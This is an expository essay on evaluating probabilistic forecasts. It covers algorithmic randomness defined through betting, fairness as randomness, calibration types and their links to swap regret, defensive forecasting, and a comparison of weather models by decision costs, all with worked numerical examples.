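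Logarithmic loss fits the betting definition so well because it makes the forecaster's regret equal to the logarithm of a gambler's capital. Suppose the forecaster gives rain a probability of $p$ and an expert gives it $q$. A gambler who trusts the expert can take a bet that multiplies his capital by $q/p$ if it rains and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ if it does not. This bet is available because its average multiplier is 1 under the forecaster's probabilities. The logarithm of the multiplier is the forecaster's loss minus the expert's. If the gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets this way every day, the logarithm of his capital is the sum of these differences, which is the forecaster's regret.

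This example is not from Derr and Williamson's paper. Dry days (outcome 0) and wet days (outcome 1) alternate, and the forecast is 0.5 every day. A gambler who stakes everything on the pattern doubles his capital daily and turns 1 into 1,024 in ten days. Under log loss, the forecaster loses $\ln 2$ a day, while an expert who predicts the alternation with certainty loses nothing. The forecaster's regret after ten days is therefore $10 \ln 2$, about 6.93, which equals the logarithm of the gambler's capital, $\ln 1{,}024$. Both the capital and the regret grow without bound, so the weather is not random with respect to these forecasts.

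Suppose instead that the forecaster says 0 before each dry day and 1 before each wet one. When the forecast is 1, no available gamble can pay a positive amount for rain, and it then rains. No gambler gains, so the same alternating weather is random with respect to the new forecasts. Corollary 39 does not cover forecasts of 0 and 1, but applying the two definitions directly leads to the same conclusion, since the forecaster's loss is zero and no expert can have a lower loss. Outcomes that are random in this sense can follow a perfectly regular pattern, provided that the forecasts already contain that pattern.

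Whether outcomes count as random depends on the choice of loss. Vovk proved that outcomes that are random under logarithmic loss are also random under any other computable, proper and mixable loss, but the reverse can fail. In a simplified version of his counterexample, every day is dry, and the forecast probability of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The total squared loss never exceeds 0.65, so the days are random under squared loss. They are not random under logarithmic loss, because a gambler who always bets everything on dry weather has a capital of $n + 1$ after $n$ days.

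Squared regret does not detect this because it weights every day equally. Against an expert who always says 0, the forecaster's squared regret on a dry day is $p^2$, which shrinks quickly. With a weight of $1/(2p)$ it becomes $p/2$, and the sum of these amounts grows without limit. Vovk showed that the usual smooth losses classify the same outcomes as random if the forecasts stay at least some fixed distance from 0 and 1.

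### Random relative to which tests?

Computability is only one way to limit the gamblers. Derr and Williamson (2022), in *Fairness and Randomness in Machine Learning*, argue that statisticians should choose the tests to suit the problem, as von Mises did. They add that statisticians must choose the tests before seeing the data, because once a sequence is known, one can always find a set of selection rules that it passes.

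Their main example is fairness. Suppose a lender's model approves 30 per cent of all applicants. A common fairness criterion requires that it also approve 30 per cent within each protected group. If the applicants form a long sequence, with 1 for approval, then each group is a selection rule and the criterion is von Mises's second condition. In the version published in 2025, Proposition 1, which follows directly from the definitions, states that decisions are fair to a set of groups exactly when they are random with respect to those groups.

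No useful decisions can therefore be fair to every conceivable group, since the rejected applicants are themselves a group. Somebody has to choose which groups count, and Derr and Williamson conclude that choosing a standard of randomness can be an ethical decision. If Martin-Löf randomness were the universal standard, decisions would have to be fair to every group that a program can pick out. They see no clear moral meaning in that requirement, and they point out that it might not even cover groups defined by gender. They also concede that such statistical criteria capture only a small part of what people mean by fairness.

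In the 2024 paper, Derr and Williamson call the focus on computability and infinite sequences a major shortcoming of algorithmic randomness, and suggest that it may explain why statisticians have made little use of the theory. The definition depends on whether capital stays bounded forever, which a finite record cannot settle. A capital of 1,024 after ten alternating days is strong evidence against a constant forecast of 0.5, but it does not show whether the definition is met.

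Propositions 35 and 40 do not depend on either idealization, because they hold after every round and for any gambler or expert. One could therefore name a few gamblers in advance and call a finite record random with respect to the forecasts if none of them wins more than a stated amount. Derr and Williamson expect many such flexible definitions to be possible but leave them to future work.

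## Scores, decisions and trust in the work of 2025 and 2026

When Derr and Williamson revised their paper in July 2025, they removed the entire discussion of randomness but kept the theorems about available gambles that it relied on. They now ask the narrower question of what the many scores for forecasts have in common and which of them one can sensibly compare.

Derr and Williamson now call a gambler "fair" if he plays only available gambles. This is a minimum standard and is unrelated to fairness between groups of people. A fair gambler may still play gambles that lose money whatever the weather, in which case his losses don't show that the forecast was good. He may also raise one stake so high that a single day decides the total. Derr and Williamson therefore restrict the gambles he may choose from and give him a belief about the outcome. He picks the permitted gamble with the highest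 expected payoff under that belief, and if he has no belief about a case, he does not bet on it.

### Eight scores in one table

This gambler's beliefs come from the finished record, so he knows things no real gambler could know in advance. Derr and Williamson treat him as a useful fiction for describing how scores work.

If the gambler knows that it rained on six of the ten days with a forecast of 0.4, his winnings depend on which bets he may play. If he may play only regret bets, without weights, he backs the expert who says 0.6 against the forecaster and wins an average of 0.04 a day, which is the forecaster's regret per day. If he may play any available gamble whose two payments, ignoring signs, add up to at most 1, he stakes 1 on rain and wins an average of 0.2 a day, which is the calibration score.

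Other combinations of knowledge and permitted bets produce other familiar scores.

| What the gambler knows | Regret bets without weights | Any available gamble of limited size |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome over all cases | Regret against the best constant forecast | Gap between the overall averages |
| Average outcome for each forecast value | Swap regret | Calibration error over all forecast values |
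| The same, within each group of people | Swap regret within groups | Multicalibration error |
| Every single outcome | Average loss | Average distance between forecast and outcome |

The entry for the gap between overall averages holds only if all the forecasts lie on the same side of the average outcome, a condition that Derr and Williamson omit. Forecaster B said 0.9 on five wet days and 0.1 on five dry ones, so his average forecast matched the average outcome and the gap is zero. But a gambler who knows only that half the days were wet will bet against rain at 0.9 and on rain at 0.1, and he will lose 0.1 every day.

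Scores that differ in only one respect obey general inequalities. If the permitted bets stay the same, knowing more cannot make the gambler poorer, so swap regret is never larger than the average loss (for losses that are zero when the forecast is perfect). A wider choice of bets cannot make him poorer either, provided his knowledge stays the same. Derr and Williamson use this to recover Kleinberg and colleagues' bound of four times the calibration error, which also holds for swap regret.

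Calibration error and average loss, the two numbers most often reported, differ in both respects. Derr and Williamson conclude that any comparison between them is misguided. This goes slightly too far, because the split of the Brier score shows that squared calibration error cannot exceed average squared loss. But a small calibration error does not guarantee a small loss, as forecaster A showed by forecasting 0.5 every day.

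None of this contradicts the theorem that calibration bets and regret bets are equally powerful, because that theorem relies on weighted regret bets. The theorem reappears in the revision as Corollary 26.

Derr and Williamson also compare their fairness rule to protection against rejecting a true hypothesis. The comparison holds only for a forecaster who foresees every outcome. If a coin is fair and the forecast is always 0.5, a gambler who knows each result beforehand wins 0.5 per toss, even though nobody without that knowledge could have given a better forecast. The scores in the bottom row therefore depend on how unpredictable the outcomes were as well as how good the forecasts were.

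### Two reasons to want calibration

In *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships*, the first version of the paper published in 2026, Derr, Finocchiaro and Williamson (2025) ask what calibration is for. They had tried to list every definition of calibration and gave up because there were too many. They found that most definitions serve one of two purposes. Some people want forecasts that come true on the cases where the forecaster made them, and others want to know in advance how much they will lose by relying on the forecasts.

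Property calibration serves the first purpose. Let $f(X)$ be the forecast of a property $\Gamma$, such as a mean or a median, for a case with features $X$ and outcome $Y$. The forecasts are property calibrated if, for every value $\gamma$ that the forecaster uses,

$$\Gamma\bigl(\text{distribution of } Y \text{ given } f(X) = \gamma\bigr) = \gamma.$$

Among the days with a median forecast of 12 degrees, for instance, the median temperature must be 12 degrees.

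Decision calibration serves the second purpose. Here the forecaster gives a full distribution $f(X)$, and a decision maker with loss $\ell$ takes the action $a(X)$ that has the lowest expected loss under it. The forecasts are decision calibrated for $\ell$ if the loss they lead him to expect equals, on average, the loss he incurs:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(Y, a(X))\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(\hat{Y}, a(X))\bigr], \quad \text{where } \hat{Y} \text{ is drawn from } f(X).$$

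The forecaster could then insure the decision maker against his losses at a price equal to the expected loss and break even in the long run. Shengjia Zhao and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021. Their definition lets a decision maker use one loss function to choose actions and another to measure the resulting losses. Derr and colleagues drop this option because they see no good reason for it.

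Distribution calibration is stronger than either. It groups cases by the value of a property of the forecast distribution, such as its most likely outcome. Within each group, the average forecast probability of every outcome must equal that outcome's frequency.

Suppose a forecaster gives dry weather 50 per cent, rain 30 per cent and snow 20 per cent every day, and the actual frequencies are 60, 20 and 20 per cent. The forecasts are property calibrated for the most likely outcome, because dry weather is the most likely outcome in both the forecasts and the actual frequencies. They are not distribution calibrated, because two of the probabilities are wrong. They are also not decision calibrated for someone who bets on dry weather every day and loses 1 whenever he is wrong, because he would expect from the forecasts to lose 0.5 a day on average but actually loses 0.4.

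Derr and colleagues prove that distribution calibration with respect to a property implies decision calibration for every loss consistent with that property. It also implies property calibration if mixing two distributions with the same property value always gives a distribution with that value. The mean meets this condition, but the variance does not. If the forecasts are only approximately calibrated, the implications need further assumptions, such as a bounded loss or a property that changes smoothly.

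For yes-or-no events, all three definitions coincide if decision calibration holds for every loss function that assigns a loss of $q$ to a false alarm and $1 - q$ to a miss, with $q$ between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the forecaster uses finitely many values. A single loss function is not enough. For example, someone who forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every day expects a squared error of 0.25 and always gets it, even if it never rains.

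Calibrated forecasts do not help everyone equally. Suppose six of twelve days are wet. The forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.4 on ten days, four of them wet, and 1 on the other two, both wet, so he is perfectly calibrated. One listener loses 0.7 by carrying an umbrella needlessly and 0.3 by getting wet, and for another these losses are reversed. With a constant forecast of 0.5, each would lose 1.8 in total. With the sharper forecasts, the first listener carries an umbrella only on the two days when rain is forecast with certainty, and loses 1.2. The second still carries one every day and loses 1.8. Derr and colleagues prove a general version of this for pairs of decision makers who face equally hard problems.

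### From calibration error to swap regret and back

Proposition 11 turns a calibration error for a property into a bound on swap regret, and the reverse. Take all cases with the forecast $\gamma$, and let $\gamma^*$ be the value the property actually had among them. Let $\bar{\nu}(\gamma)$ be the average of the identification function over these cases, with its sign chosen so that the average is positive when the forecast is too high. For the mean, this makes the function $\gamma - y$. The proposition uses two constants, $N$ and $M$, that limit how fast this average moves away from zero as the forecast moves away from the truth:

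$$N\,|\gamma - \gamma^*| \le |\bar{\nu}(\gamma)| \le M\,|\gamma - \gamma^*|.$$

The loss must be the integral of the identification function over $\gamma$. If the calibration error $|\gamma - \gamma^*|$ is at most $\alpha$, the average swap regret on these cases is at most $\frac{M}{2}\alpha^2$. If the average swap regret is at most $\beta$, the calibration error is at most $\sqrt{2\beta/N}$. The square arises because the regret is the area under $\bar{\nu}$ between $\gamma^*$ and $\gamma$. When $\bar{\nu}$ is a straight line of slope $M$, that region is a triangle with base $\alpha$ and height $M\alpha$.

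For the mean, $M$ and $N$ are both 1 and the loss is half the squared error. On the ten days with a forecast of 0.4, the calibration error is 0.2, so the bound on swap regret is $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$ a day. The actual swap regret is also 0.02 a day, since it is half the regret under the full squared error, which was 0.4 over the ten days. In the other direction, a swap regret of 0.02 bounds the calibration error at $\sqrt{2 \times 0.02} = 0.2$.

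The match is looser for a median, where the loss is half the absolute error and the constants depend on how densely the outcomes cluster around the median. If between 5 and 10 per cent of temperatures fall within each degree near the median, then $N = 0.05$ and $M = 0.1$. A forecast that is 2 degrees off has a swap regret of at most 0.2, but a swap regret of at most 0.2 implies only that the forecast is off by at most 2.8 degrees.

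This numerical link does not contradict the claim that scores are incomparable, because that claim is about average loss. Calibration error and swap regret are in the same row of the table because both use the average outcome for each forecast value. Proposition 11 correctly gives forecaster A a swap regret of zero, but it does not limit his average loss.

### Correct losses from wrong forecasts

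Example 26 in the paper, with some numbers filled in here, shows how far the two purposes of calibration can diverge. After a cloudy morning, the temperature at noon is 0 or 2 degrees with equal probability. After a clear one, it is 0 degrees half the time, and −2 or 2 degrees a quarter of the time each. The true means are therefore 1 and 0. A forecaster swaps them, announcing a mean of 0 after cloudy mornings and 1 after clear ones. He also announces that his squared error will average 2 after cloudy mornings and 3 after clear ones.

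Both error estimates are exactly right. After cloudy mornings his squared error is 0 or 4, and after clear ones it is 9 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise. Someone who insured against these errors would pay a fair price. But every forecast of the mean is wrong, and correct forecasts would reduce the average squared error by 1 on both kinds of day.

Derr and colleagues illustrate the choice between definitions of calibration with a system that predicted how likely eighth-grade pupils in Wisconsin's public schools were to graduate on time. Officials used the predictions to sort pupils into high, medium and low risk of dropping out. Among pupils with the same predicted probability, the share who graduated differed from that probability, so the system failed ordinary calibration. It also failed distribution calibration with respect to the risk categories, because the average prediction in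 a category did not match its graduation rate. But pupils in the high-risk category graduated less often than the others, which Derr and colleagues count as property calibration. Whether the system was decision calibrated depends on the loss assigned to putting a pupil in the wrong category.

Their verdict on property calibration is generous, because their own definition requires the graduation rate in the high-risk category to fall within the range that defines high risk, and a correct ordering of the categories does not guarantee that. They add, however, that the schools' policy depended only on how pupils ranked, so no calibration beyond the ranking was needed.

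### Trust in the number and trust in the forecaster

Researchers often say that calibration makes predictions trustworthy. Derr and colleagues put "trustworthy" in quotation marks and decline to define it, because they think it should mean more than any of their formal conditions. They relate calibration to the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says that someone who knows they will believe tomorrow that the chance of rain is 40 per cent should already believe it today. For yes-or-no events, calibration has the same form, with the actual frequency of the event in place of today's belief. They offer the slogan that nature "trusts" calibrated predictions, but call it debatable. People who hear a forecast need not trust nature, and even if they do, they need not trust the predictions that nature "trusts".

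A forecaster may also achieve a good calibration record without knowing anything about the subject. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that produce forecasts by correcting past mistakes, an approach dating back to Vovk and colleagues in 2005. Suppose the only test is whether the average forecast matches the frequency of rain. The forecaster keeps a running count of rainy days minus the sum of his forecasts. He forecasts 0 when the count is 0, and 1 when it is 1. The count is always 0 or 1, whatever the weather, so after 100 days his average forecast is within 0.01 of the frequency of rain. But he is wrong every day if wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one.

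Checking each forecast value would expose him, since it rains whenever he says 0. But a forecaster can pass that check too by keeping more elaborate records and randomising his forecasts, as Foster and Vohra showed in 1998. Recht argues in Theory of Computing Report's *Calibrated Games* (2026) that essentially the same procedure works for very general collections of tests, as long as the forecaster knows them in advance. In the abstract of a DIMACS talk, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2026), Perdomo asks what a proven track record is worth if forecasters can always "cook their books".

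This complicates the advice that statisticians should choose their tests before seeing the data, since a forecaster who learns the tests can prepare for them if he sees outcomes as he goes along. A model frozen before the test cannot adjust as outcomes arrive, though earlier corrections may still help if the new cases resemble the old ones.

Bookkeeping also cannot guarantee a low loss. As Theory of Computing Report explains, an opponent who chooses the outcome after hearing a forecast of 0 or 1 can make it wrong every time, so the forecaster can only aim for low regret against a limited set of rivals. A rival outside that set who understands the weather may still do much better. Calibration can therefore justify taking a 40 per cent forecast of rain at face value, whoever made it, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster understands the weather.

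### Weather forecasts judged by decisions

Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*, tested decision calibration on real forecasts. They compared the physics-based ensemble model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with ArchesWeatherGen, a machine-learning model. Each model produced 50 possible futures per forecast, up to 15 days ahead, for Europe in 2021. A simulated decision maker then chose the action with the lowest expected cost. Raeth and Ludwig recorded the action's actual cost and the "cost gap", the difference between its expected and actual cost.

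In one task, a farmer decides whether to protect crops from frost. At 15 days ahead, the two models performed about equally well on a standard score for the whole forecast distribution. For hardy crops, which die only in severe cold, the machine-learning model had a cost gap up to 19 per cent smaller and led to costs up to 15 per cent lower. For sensitive crops, its gap was up to 15 per cent larger and it led to costs up to 11 per cent higher. In a similar task about heat protection, at 10 days ahead, the machine-learning model reduced the gap by up to 18 per cent and costs by up to 9 per cent at high temperature thresholds.

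The models differed little in a third task, in which a wind-farm operator promises an amount of power in advance. Raeth and Ludwig suspect this is because the operator needs good forecasts across the whole range of wind speeds, which is also what standard scores measure. At long lead times, the operator's best choice was often to switch the turbines off at a small fixed cost, which made the cost gap zero however poor the forecast was.

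A more general weakness of the cost gap as a measure of decision calibration is that it penalises even a perfect probability. Raeth and Ludwig calculated the gap for each forecast separately and then averaged the results, so that errors in opposite directions would not cancel. Suppose the forecast correctly gives a 20 per cent chance of frost, and a lost crop and needless protection each cost 5. The farmer leaves the crop unprotected and expects to lose 1. He loses 5 one time in five and nothing otherwise, so his average loss is 1 and the forecast is decision calibrated. But his cost gap is 4 when there is frost and 1 when there is none, which gives an average of 1.6.

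The decision makers' costs are firmer evidence, and they also show the ranking of the models changing with the crop. But Raeth and Ludwig invented the cost functions and covered only one year. They also checked each model against a different reconstruction of the weather, which may explain some of the difference between the models. A farmer choosing between the two would need to repeat the comparison with the costs of their own crop.
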